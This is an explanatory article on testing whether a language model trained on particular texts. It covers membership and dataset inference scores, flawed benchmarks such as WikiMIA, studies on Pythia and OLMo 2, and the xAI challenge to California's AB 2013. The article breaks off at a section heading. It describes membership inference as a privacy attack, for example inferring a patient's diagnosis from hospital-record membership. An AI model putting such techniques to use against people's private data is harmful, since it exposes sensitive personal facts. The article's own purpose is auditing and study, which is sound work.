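# Testing What Data an AI Model Was Trained On: Membership and Dataset Inference as Evidence and as a Leak

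## What a verifier wants to confirm and what a developer wants to keep private

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer, the company or laboratory that trains it, adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large collection of documents well. Developers often keep the contents of that collection private, but others have reasons to want them checked, and whoever does the checking is the verifier. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, mention a scholarly publisher that suspects its journals were used to train a model, and an AI company that wonders whether a competitor trained on its proprietary reasoning dataset. Regulators ask because of data protection law. States that sign an agreement about AI development would also want to check each other's compliance,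 which Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

Membership inference tests whether one record was in the training data. Dataset inference tests whether a whole collection was, by pooling weak signals from many records. Both work because a model behaves slightly differently on text it trained on. A verifier can use that difference to check a developer's claims, but anyone else can also use it to learn things the developer meant to keep private.

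### How a model scores a text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each of its tokens.

Suppose a model gives the three words "discharged on Tuesday", in their context, probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The phrase as a whole then has a probability of 0.01. Such products shrink towards zero as a text gets longer, so researchers take the negative logarithm of each probability and average them:

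loss = −(1/L) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 given token 1) + … + log p(token L given all before it)]

where L is the number of tokens. For the example the loss is about 1.54. If the model had trained on a document with that phrase in it, the three probabilities might be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and the loss would fall to about 0.88. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss (4.6 and 2.4 here) and carries the same information.

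Training lowers this number on the training documents, and the tests try to detect what remains of that reduction. Niu and colleagues note that a verifier can obtain the loss of a text in a single pass through the model, without having it write anything. But a low loss alone is weak evidence of membership, because a stock phrase has a low loss in any competent model, whether or not the document it came from was in the training data.

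A verifier's level of access determines how much of this it can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define these levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, the verifier sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to tokens, from which the verifier can compute the loss. White-box access covers everything in the model, including the weights. Usage varies, and Niu and colleagues call their setting black-box although their auditor receives the probability of every token. Most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A verifier with only that access has to estimate the loss or do without it.

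Even white-box access usually doesn't include the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes it as covering weights, training procedure and source code, but typically not the training set. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation and internal test results.

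### The claims

A developer could open its dataset to an inspector, but the inspector would still need evidence linking that dataset to the model's weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), a catalogue of unsolved technical questions in the field, points out that a clean dataset does not guarantee a clean model, since the developer may have trained on a different dataset from the one it showed.

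The same paper distinguishes assessment, which means finding out what data a model was trained on, from verification, which means confirming or refuting a specific claim about a given dataset and a given model. Some of these claims are much harder to check than others.

An inclusion claim is a claim that a developer trained a model on certain data. The developer might make the claim itself, for example by stating that it used a corpus licensed from a publisher. A publisher might also allege that a model was trained on its archive, and the developer might deny it.

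An exclusion claim is a claim that the developer did not train the model on certain data, such as a restricted dataset on dangerous pathogens.

A completeness claim is the claim that the developer used nothing outside the corpus it declared. It is by far the most demanding of these claims because it includes an exclusion claim about every text outside that corpus. A verifier who tests one text at a time would have to guess which undeclared texts to test.

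### The secrets

A developer may want to hide the training text itself because it is valuable, as with a dataset of worked reasoning that a company paid experts to write, or because a contract forbids passing it on. The text may also contain personal data. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, observe that developers train text predictors and chatbots extensively on users' messages, searches, chats and comments.

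The fact that a record was in the training data can also be sensitive, even when the person who learns it already has the whole record. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with a certain disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data learns that the patient has the disease.

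A developer also wants to keep private which data sources it used and in what proportions. A California law, AB 2013, has since January 2026 required developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public." According to a press report that SoylentNews reposted in March 2026, xAI counted its sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods as trade secrets, and argued that if OpenAI discovered an important dataset that xAI was using and OpenAI was not, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it. Dataset sizes matter because anyone who knows them can work out much of the mixture.

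The argument is plausible, but xAI has not so far persuaded a court with it. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 5 March 2026, and wrote that the company had offered "frequent abstractions and hypotheticals" in place of specific harms. The law firm Jones Walker, in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, cautions that he ruled only on the demanding standard for emergency relief and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of its case, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported, and ten days later the court had yet to publish a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

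Even if AB 2013 survives, Popular AI notes that it does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, so an illustrator may learn where and when a developer collected images without learning whether her drawing was among them.

A verifier wants to know whether particular data was used in training. When that data is a hospital record or comes from an unannounced source, the developer wants to conceal the same fact. Nothing in the query itself distinguishes an audit from an attack. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026), which presents a new membership inference test, calls the technique "inherently dual-use" and asks readers to use it only for authorised auditing, controlled research and evaluating privacy risks.

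### Reading a test result

These tests produce scores, which are evidence only if someone knows how often they are wrong. Testers usually start by assuming that the document was not in the training data, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. Niu and colleagues adopt this assumption so that a document becomes suspect only when the evidence against the assumption is strong enough.

Suppose a verifier has nine documents whose status it already knows. Four are members, meaning that they were in the training data, and their losses are 1.9, 2.2, 2.5 and 3.0. Five are non-members, with losses of 2.4, 2.7, 2.8, 3.1 and 3.3. If the verifier classifies any document with a loss below 2.45 as "trained on", it correctly flags two of the four members, a true positive rate of 50%, and wrongly flags one of the five non-members, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the cut-off to 3.05 would flag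 all four members, but also three of the five non-members.

Because both rates change with the cut-off, papers often report the AUC, which does not depend on it. The AUC is the fraction of member and non-member pairs in which the member has the lower loss. Here that is 16 of 20 pairs, or 0.8, while guessing would give 0.5. The AUC is useful for comparing tests, but it is a poor guide to a single accusation. A court would care about the false positive rate at the cut-off the expert used, and a test with a respectable AUC can still have a high false positive rate there.

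Suppose the verifier then tests a tenth document, whose status is unknown, and finds a loss of 2.3. The p-value is the probability of a loss at least that low under the null hypothesis that the document is a non-member. Its loss is lower than those of all five known non-members. If it is also a non-member, the chance that it ranks lowest of the six is 1/6, or about 0.17. That is almost no evidence, and the p-value can't be any smaller with only five comparison documents. If the verifier had 99 non-members and only one had a loss as low as 2.3, the p-value would be 2/100, or 0.02. These calculations hold only if the comparison documents are of the same kind as the suspect one. Niu and colleagues require both to come from the same underlying distribution.

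A large p-value means only that the test did not detect the document, which may have been in the training data but left too little trace in the model. Such a test can therefore support a claim of inclusion in a way that it cannot support a claim of exclusion.

### From privacy attack to audit tool

Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference as an attack. They attacked classifiers, which are models that sort records into categories, and built them with commercial services that Google and Amazon offered at the time. These services trained a model on data the customer uploaded, then let the customer query the model without seeing its internals.

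The attacker cannot tell how such a model responds to its own training records. So the researchers trained "shadow models", imitations of the target, on data they had chosen. They queried each shadow model with records from its training set and with others it had not trained on, and labelled the outputs "in" or "out". They then trained another model on these labelled outputs to tell the two apart, and applied it to the target's outputs.

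On models trained with 10,000 shopping records, the attack reached a median accuracy of 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's in its default configuration. Guessing would score 50%. The attack still reached 90% against Google's service when the attacker had no real data and used synthetic records for the shadow models.

The team also used hospital discharge records from Texas, which list diagnoses, procedures and causes of injury. They used Google's service to train a model on 10,000 of these records to predict which of 100 main procedures a patient had. For half of the procedures, more than 70% of the records the attack labelled as members really were members, and for over 20 procedures, more than 85% were. The model predicted the correct procedure for 66% of its training records and 51% of new ones. A gap like that is a sign of overfitting, where a model learns its training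 examples too closely. The researchers name overfitting as a common cause of the leak, but not the only one.

These percentages come from test sets that were half members and half non-members, so they overstate how reliable the attack's positive results would be if members were rare. On the shopping data, the attack identified nearly every member, and its median precision (the share of flagged records that were members) against Google's model was 94%, which implies a false positive rate of about 6%. At the same rates, if only one record in a hundred were a member, about one in seven flagged records would be a member.

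Two members of that team, Song and Shmatikov, proposed the audit use in 2018. They imagined a person who wants to know whether a company trained a text model on her messages. She can send only a few queries, and each returns a ranked list of words without probabilities. Song and Shmatikov found that a model ranks an unusual word much higher when it appears in a context from the training text. This signal worked on models with little overfitting, such as their predictor of Reddit comments, which was slightly more accurate on new text (20.6%) than on its training text (18.4%). When they chose queries for their rare words, one query gave an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the task, and eight gave nearly perfect separation. These figures do not carry over to a single document in a model trained on a large part of the web, because the audit looked for a user's text in small networks trained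 on text from hundreds or thousands of users.

*RepoMark* (2025), which deals with models that write computer code, calls membership inference a "confidentiality attack" and, a paragraph later, a passive method for auditing data use, meaning that nobody has to mark the data beforehand. It also warns auditors that researchers can tune error rates on examples they know were or were not in the training data, but those labels are missing in a real dispute, so the error rates are no longer guaranteed.

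Reuel and colleagues find membership inference attractive because it needs only queries to the model, so the developer discloses less. The main alternative they discuss is a protocol in which the developer proves that training on the stated data produced the stated weights. That protocol requires the developer to give the verifier its training data, weights and code, and it can miss small additions of harmful data. They present membership inference as a possible approach rather than a working one, and they list as open questions how to make it work for large-scale verification in black-box settings and how to formalise a check that licensed data was used correctly. They also leave to future research how to verify that a developer did *not* train on a given dataset or sample, including licensed data whose terms forbid training.

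## Testing a single record

To test one record, a verifier runs it through the model, computes a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the record's tokens, and compares the score with a threshold. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, counted at least ten new tests of this kind in 2024. The tests differ mostly in how they compute the score. Most take a passage of 256 tokens or fewer, not a whole document.

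Apart from the plain loss, all the scores below try to correct for how easy the text is to predict.

### Scores that need little more than the model

The simplest test flags a text when its loss is below a threshold γ:

member if loss(x) < γ

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) notes that this test wrongly flags many simple, predictable passages as training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) measured the problem on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, with another 25,000 held back. Overall, the loss test was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the test should be most reliable, only 48% were members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members at all. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the true positive rate at a low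 false positive rate.

The zlib ratio divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program:

zlib score(x) = loss(x) / compressed size of x

Zlib shortens repetitive text more than varied text, so a passage's compressed size is a rough measure of its difficulty that doesn't depend on the model or its training data. If two passages of equal length both have a loss of 2.4, but one compresses to 300 bytes and the other to 600, dividing loss by compressed size gives scores of 0.008 and 0.004. The passage with the lower score is more suspicious because the model predicts it equally well even though it is less repetitive.

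Min-K% Prob, which *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced, ignores the easy tokens. It averages only over the set E of the k% of tokens that the model found least likely:

Min-K%(x) = −(1/|E|) × sum over E of log p(token given all before it)

Any competent model predicts the easy tokens, so they dilute the signal. Suppose a passage has five tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.01, and that training on the passage would raise the last two to 0.10 and 0.03. The ordinary loss, averaged over all five tokens, would fall from 1.69 to 1.33. With k set to 40, Min-K% averages the loss over only the last two tokens, and that average would fall from 3.80 to 2.90.

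*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to wrongly flag texts made entirely of common words as training data, because they have no unlikely tokens to examine. A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's score using the probabilities the model assigns to every token in its vocabulary at that position. Closed models such as GPT-3 do not provide all of these probabilities.

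Another approach compares the text with slightly altered copies of itself:

neighbourhood score(x) = loss(x) − average loss of the altered copies

The altered copies should be about as hard to predict as the original. If the model predicts the original much better, it may have trained on it. Testers usually make the copies by having a second language model replace some of the words. Maini and colleagues also tried typos, deletions, extra spaces and changes of case. A substitute word can make a sentence clumsier, though, and then any model would predict the original better.

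### Comparing with other models

The most direct way to find out how hard a text is to predict is to ask a similar model that never trained on it:

reference score(x) = loss of x under the target − loss of x under the reference model

A stock phrase might have a loss of 0.9 under both models, so its score is 0. A passage with a loss of 2.3 under the target and 2.6 under the reference scores −0.3, which is some evidence of membership. A suitable reference model is hard to find because it should have trained on the same kind of data as the target but not on the same documents. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, point out that developers tend to collect everything available on the web, so their datasets overlap.

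Carlini and colleagues turned this comparison into a proper statistical test, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA. The tester trains many reference models on random samples of data, so that some of them include the record and the others do not. This gives two sets of losses for that record, IN and OUT. The tester fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to each set and asks which curve explains the target model's loss better:

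Λ(x) = p(observed loss | IN) / p(observed loss | OUT)

The tester flags the record if Λ is above a threshold, and the threshold sets the false positive rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more members at the same false positive rate, provided that the two distributions, which LiRA has to estimate, are correct.

Suppose a verifier trains 128 reference models, half of them with a certain news article. The models trained on the article have a mean loss of 2.10 on it, the others have a mean of 2.30, and the standard deviation is 0.10 in both groups. The target model's loss is 2.10, which is at the peak of the IN curve and two standard deviations below the mean of the OUT curve. The OUT curve's height there is 0.135 of its peak, so the ratio of the IN curve's height to the OUT curve's is 1/0.135, or about 7.4.

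So this loss is about seven times as likely if the model trained on the article. A verifier who accepts only 1% false positives still would not flag the article, because the cut-off would be about 2.07. Only 1% of models that never saw the article would have a loss below that, and a loss of 2.07 is about 14 times as likely if the model trained on it. If the verifier accepts 5% false positives, the cut-off rises to 2.14 and the verifier would flag the article.

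The result depends heavily on the gap between the two means. If they were 2.28 and 2.30, the same loss of 2.10 would give a ratio of only about 1.5. Large language models are closer to this case.

LiRA's main advantage is that it compares each record's loss with what is normal for that record, since a loss of 2.10 may be unusual for one article and ordinary for another. But it requires training all those models, some of them on data that includes the record. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes offline LiRA, which takes less computation because it omits the IN models and only tests whether the loss is unusual for a model that never saw the record. Training even one extra copy of a large language model still costs more than most testers can afford, so most tests on language models have used scores that take less computation.

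### The error behind the early successes

The scores that need less compute seemed to work. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* reported that Min-K% Prob beat the best earlier method by 7.4% in AUC on WikiMIA, a test set introduced in the same paper. WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. The labels are very probably correct for any model trained between those dates.

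But the two groups also differ in date, and so in topics, names and style. Maini and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile, to test whether this mattered. The Pile has a validation part that the models never trained on and that covers the same period as the rest. Min-K% Prob reached an AUC close to 0.7 on WikiMIA, but close to 0.5 on Wikipedia articles from the Pile's training and validation parts. The AUC also ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across random samples of the Pile.

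They then replaced the older articles in WikiMIA, the supposed members, with Wikipedia articles from the Pile's validation set. Neither group now contained members, so a real membership test should have had an AUC of about 0.5. Min-K% Prob still reached 0.7, because it had been distinguishing old articles from new ones.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, went further with "blind" tests that use only the text and never query the model. On WikiMIA, they extracted every date from a passage and classified the passage as a member if none was later than 2022. This identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published test that did query a model. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, identified 94.7%.

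Das and colleagues' blind tests beat the best published result on all eight datasets they examined, though sometimes only narrowly. One group had tried to avoid the problem by comparing scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, but the March papers were still about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", which was left over from a conference deadline that month. On this dataset, the blind test had a true positive rate of 2.7% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best published result, so both were nearly useless.

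Meeus and colleagues found the same flaw in six datasets used in more than ten papers. They report that in most recent work, researchers collected members and non-members after the model's release by guessing what was in its training data. They recommend random assignment instead, for example by using the random training and test splits of open models or by inserting random sequences before training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses copies of a model saved partway through training. Data the model was trained on before such a checkpoint counts as members, data it was trained on afterwards counts as non-members, and both come from the same distribution.

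The older scores may still detect membership in some cases, but these datasets could not show it. Yet WikiMIA is still in use. *Gap-K%* (2026) evaluates another new score on it and on a dataset from the Pile. Results on commercial models need the same scrutiny. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* reports detecting an average of 42% of members at a 5% false positive rate on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, using only their text output. That would be remarkable if it held up, but the models' developers do not publish the training data, so the labels are hard to confirm. A reader would also want to know how well a blind test does on the same texts.

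### Why the signal is weak

In 2024, Duan and colleagues ran the first large comparison that avoided the date problem. They applied five scores (loss, reference model, zlib, neighbourhood and Min-K%) to Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters (weights). They took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. No score reached an AUC of 0.6, except on code from GitHub. For the largest model on Wikipedia text, the reference model score had an AUC of 0.579, and the others were between 0.516 and 0.524.

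They attribute this partly to the size of the training data, since a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens is unlikely to memorise any one passage. In copies of the Pythia models saved during training, the scores improved early on and then declined as the models were trained on more data. Developers also usually train for about one epoch, or one pass through the data, while much of the earlier success with membership inference involved models trained for more than ten. Maini and colleagues had earlier proved, for a simplified model, that the success of any membership test falls towards that of guessing as the training set grows.

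The other cause is that text has no clear line between members and non-members, because documents share quotations, boilerplate and common phrases. Duan and colleagues split Wikipedia articles from the Pile's test set into overlapping runs of seven words and found that, on average, 32.5% of the runs also appeared in the training data. The share was 41% for biomedical papers and 76.9% for GitHub code. The model was therefore trained on large parts of these "non-members".

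When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with little overlap, the tests separated them from members more easily. But Meeus and colleagues warn that such filtering can bring back a distribution shift, because the non-members that remain are all unusual texts.

Near-copies cause the opposite problem. When Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in texts from the training data, the tests classified the altered texts as non-members, often more firmly than they did real non-members. So a verifier who holds a slightly different version of a document may get a negative result even though the developer trained on what a publisher would consider the same work.

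### LiRA on language models

The poor results did not show whether the scores were weak or there was little to find. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. For each experiment, the researchers drew a pool of texts from C4, a public collection of web text, and trained each model on a random half of it. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models. Doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

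LiRA clearly beat guessing, but not by much. When models were trained for one epoch on the amount of data a standard rule recommends for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for the model with 85 million parameters, 0.547 for the one with 489 million and 0.553 for the largest, so larger models were not consistently easier to test. Among the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for one model, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing.

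Hayes and colleagues also found that many individual verdicts were unstable. For many members, LiRA had close to a 50% chance of being correct, and its verdict could change if the target model was trained on the same data in a different order. This instability matters more to a verifier than the AUC does, because a developer could retrain on the same data and get a different verdict.

The researchers see their figures as an upper bound on what tests that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. Extrapolating from these figures to today's largest models is risky, because those models have far more parameters than the ones tested and the results were uneven across model sizes.

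### Two studies of OLMo 2

Two studies from October 2026 used OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes both the models and their training data, so researchers know which documents are members.

In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods that need no labelled examples, and three that do, on models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. For each of nine kinds of text, they collected non-members from the same source as the members and discarded any non-member with 20% or more of its 13-token runs in the training data. They then chose members that matched the non-members in vocabulary and, where they could, in date and quality. A bag-of-words classifier could not distinguish the two groups, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of text.

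The zlib ratio, one of the oldest of the 15 methods, did best, with an average AUC of 0.68. The average across methods was 0.58. This average rose from 0.56 on the smallest model to 0.60 on the 13-billion-parameter model, but only to 0.61 on the largest. The best method that learns from labelled examples also reached 0.68, but its AUC fell to 0.61 on kinds of text it had not been trained on.

GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the developers had included in the training data, was the one large exception to these averages. The five best methods had an average AUC of 0.97 on it for the largest model. Other maths text, such as forum discussions and web pages, was no easier to detect than ordinary prose. The number of copies in the training data does not seem to explain the difference, because web pages with nine copies were harder to detect than another set of curated maths problems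 with an average of 1.5 copies. So a verifier is much more likely to detect training on a curated problem set than on a web page.

Shi and colleagues then chose the members at random instead of matching them. For some combinations of method and text, the AUC changed by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, it rose by 0.29 for the plain loss test and fell by 0.31 for the zlib ratio. A poorly matched comparison can therefore obscure real evidence of membership or produce false evidence of it.

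In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) took the 1-billion model at the start of its mid-training, a stage in which the institute trained it on another 50 billion tokens of selected text, and repeated that stage with extra documents inserted. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, each pair matched for source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. Everything else stayed the same, including the order of the data. The institute's own model, trained on the same data without the inserted documents, served as the control.

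The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the model had not trained on either document before and then trained on the inserted one once. Relative to the twin, that single exposure lowered the inserted document's loss by an average of 0.022 more than its partner's. The inserted document showed the larger drop in 85.4% of pairs. Training on a document once therefore leaves a trace that is clear across thousands of pairs.

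The trace was rarely enough to identify a single document as a member. Even with the twin as the reference model, the test had an AUC of 0.767 and caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The difference within a pair had a standard deviation of 0.031, larger than the average effect. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise raised the share of members caught to 8.8%. Without any reference model, the AUC was 0.519 for the loss, 0.527 for Min-K% and 0.517 for the zlib ratio.

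That last figure conflicts with the 0.68 for the zlib ratio in *OLMO-DETECT*. A likely reason is that Shi and colleagues matched their texts for vocabulary, date and quality but, as Banaei and colleagues point out, not for difficulty. Some of the 0.68 may reflect texts that are easier to predict whether or not the model was trained on them. The mix of texts also differs, and the maths problems raise the average in *OLMO-DETECT*.

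Nobody outside the developer's organisation would normally have a twin. Banaei and colleagues also tried more realistic references. A model that the institute had trained on the same data in a different order was almost as good as the twin, with an AUC of 0.745, but few developers publish their data in enough detail for anyone to train such a model. The saved model from before mid-training, which a tester could download, gave an AUC of only 0.603.

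With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the test caught 52% of the posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of the scientific papers, again at a 1% false positive rate. Training had a similar average effect on both, but the effect is easier to see in the posts because they are short and often formulaic, so their scores vary less.

Most of the text inserted in the experiment was scientific papers from arXiv, a preprint server. Training on this text also made arXiv papers that the model had never seen easier to predict, by 0.042 per token. That is more than the 0.023 that an inserted paper gained over its partner. Without comparison papers of the same kind, a verifier would mostly be measuring whether the model had trained on similar papers.

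### Repetition, fine-tuning and forgetting

Repeating a document in the training data is the most reliable way to strengthen the signal. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers several times, and the effect on the loss grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. In this comparison, at a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 6% of papers included once, 14% of those included twice, 41% of those included four times and 79% of those included eight times. These rates are rough because each group had only about 100 pairs and one or two documents determined the threshold. Hayes and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, which raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

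Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, often involves several passes over the same records. A verifier should therefore have a better chance of detecting a specialised fine-tuning set than a page from the original web data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. Developers can compute this ratio without running an attack to get an early warning of how exposed the records are.

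Later training weakens the trace a document leaves in the model. Banaei and colleagues scored their documents with 24 copies of the model saved throughout mid-training. By the end, documents from the first sixth of mid-training had kept at most 21% of their peak effect, while those from the last sixth had kept 82%. The two groups were still about equally detectable, because training steps shrink during mid-training and the early documents had therefore had a much larger peak effect. With a different step-size schedule, the early documents might have been harder to detect.

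When Banaei and colleagues used the institute's complete recipe to turn both finished models into chat assistants, 89% of the average effect remained. Document format mattered more. When they inserted papers in LaTeX, the code scientists write them in, and then tested the text of the PDF version, about a third of the effect remained. A verifier should therefore test the version the developer probably used, if it can find that out.

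### How often an accusation is right

As with the attack on shopping records, the share of accusations that are correct falls when members are rare. Suppose a verifier tests 10,000 documents, 1% of which are members, with a test that has a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%:

- of the 100 members, the test flags 5
- of the 9,900 non-members, it flags 99

Only 5 of the 104 accusations, about 5%, are correct. If half of the documents were members, 83% of the accusations from the same test would be correct. An accusation is therefore much more likely to be correct when the verifier already has good independent reasons to suspect the document than when the verifier is searching a large archive for matches. In both cases, the verifier still needs to know the false positive rate, which is hard to establish for a production model.

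Banaei and colleagues did the same calculation with their own results. With the twin as reference and 0.2% of the candidates as members, more than 99% of flagged documents would be non-members. They also tried to list members with no more than about 5% of the entries wrong. Using the plain comparison with the twin, they could not list any documents, even when half of the candidates were members. Using the noise-adjusted version, they listed 54 of the 4,832 members on average. But pooling the scores of about a dozen matched pairs was usually enough to detect that the model had trained on the collection.

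## Testing a whole dataset

A dozen matched pairs were enough for Banaei and colleagues, although a single document was not, because chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The standard deviation is 0.031 for one pair and 0.031/√12, or about 0.009, for the average of 12. The effect of 0.022 on the loss is smaller than the noise for one pair, but about two and a half times the noise for the average of 12.

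Those pairs came with an unusually good reference model. A verifier who has only the suspect model gets a much weaker signal from each text and has to combine results from many more texts.

### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose the verifier has n texts in the suspect set, the collection whose use in training is in question, and another n in a held-out set that the developer is known not to have trained on. Each text has a score, such as its loss. Let d be the gap between the two sets' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a set. A t-test compares that gap with the variation that chance would produce:

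t ≈ d × √(n/2)

The square root appears because each average varies by 1/√n standard deviations, and the difference between two such averages varies by √(2/n).

A difference of d = 0.1 is almost useless for judging one text, since it corresponds to an AUC of 0.53. With 100 texts in each set, t is 0.71 and the p-value is about 0.24, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. With 1,000 texts in each set, t is 2.24 and the p-value is about 0.013.

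The gap in a sample will be somewhat larger or smaller than the true one, so the verifier needs about 900 texts in each set to have an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.1. If d were 0.05, it would need about 3,600.

The formula gives the same p-value whatever caused the gap. Suppose a publisher submits short news reports as its suspect set and longer feature articles as its held-out set. Suppose also that the feature articles are slightly harder for any language model to predict, by 0.1 standard deviations. With 1,000 texts in each set, the p-value is again about 0.013, even though the developer trained on neither set.

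Collecting more texts makes this worse. With 10,000 in each set, the same distribution shift gives a p-value below one in a trillion. A tiny p-value rules out chance, but the difference could still come from either training or distribution shift, which were confused in the early WikiMIA results. A shift in the other direction can hide training, because a held-out set that is easier to predict by 0.1 standard deviations would cancel a training effect of the same size.

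### From classifiers to language models

A team led by Pratyush Maini introduced dataset inference in 2021 to let the owner of a private training set show that a model was derived from it. The method was for classifiers, which have a boundary between each pair of categories. Training tends to push the training examples away from these boundaries, so new examples lie closer to them. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) says that the 2021 method estimated each record's distance from the boundary with random walks, which alter the record in small random steps. The method could then compare the distances for a whole set of records with the distances for records the model had never seen.

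LLM Dataset Inference, the 2024 version for language models, replaces the distance with membership scores. Maini and colleagues illustrate it with a writer who suspects a developer trained on her books. She gives a neutral arbiter passages from the published books and similar unreleased passages. The arbiter needs grey-box access to the model to compute its losses on these passages.

The arbiter randomly splits both the suspect set and the held-out set into an A half and a B half. It then runs the A halves through the model and computes 52 membership scores for each text, including the loss, the zlib ratio, Min-K% Prob, and comparisons with altered copies and reference models. Many of these scores overlap. For example, some differ only in whether they use a ratio or a difference.

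Next, the arbiter fits a linear model to the A halves, labeling suspect texts 0 and held-out texts 1, which gives each score a weight. The arbiter has to learn new weights for each kind of text because no single score works for all of them. For example, comparisons with altered copies were necessary for the Pile's general web text but useless for another of its web collections, where perplexity worked.

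With 52 scores, a linear model will always find some combination that separates the A halves, even if only by luck. The arbiter therefore applies the fitted weights to the B halves, which were not used to fit them. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the suspect texts have lower combined scores, on average, than the held-out ones.

Because the result depends on the split, Maini and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten random splits and combine the p-values:

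p(combined) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

This rule is cautious because the combined p-value is never smaller than the largest of the ten. Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, so a dataset passes the 0.1 threshold only if the individual splits give p-values of around 0.01 or lower.

### Results on the Pile

Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models, comparing texts from the training and validation parts of all 20 subsets of the Pile. With 1,000 texts, the p-value for the 12-billion-parameter model was below 0.1 on every subset. For more than half of the subsets, about 100 texts were enough. Detection was easier on larger models and on models whose developers had not removed duplicates from the training data.

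To check for false positives, they split each validation set in two and treated one half as the suspect set. All the p-values were above 0.1. A test with an actual false positive rate of 10% would produce about two false positives in 20 comparisons, so the cautious way they combined p-values probably partly explains why there were none.

Many of the p-values for real training data were surprisingly low, at around 10⁻³⁰ or below. By the formula above, with 1,000 texts in each set, a p-value that low requires a d of about 0.5, or an AUC of about 0.64 for single texts. Duan and colleagues found no score that reached 0.6 on the Pile, except on GitHub code. Combining 52 scores probably explains some of the difference, and a slight mismatch between the training and validation parts could explain some too. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, points out that documents in some parts of the Pile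 are ordered in time, so their content drifts. The check for false positives could not detect such a mismatch because it compared validation texts only with other validation texts.

### When the held-out set does not match

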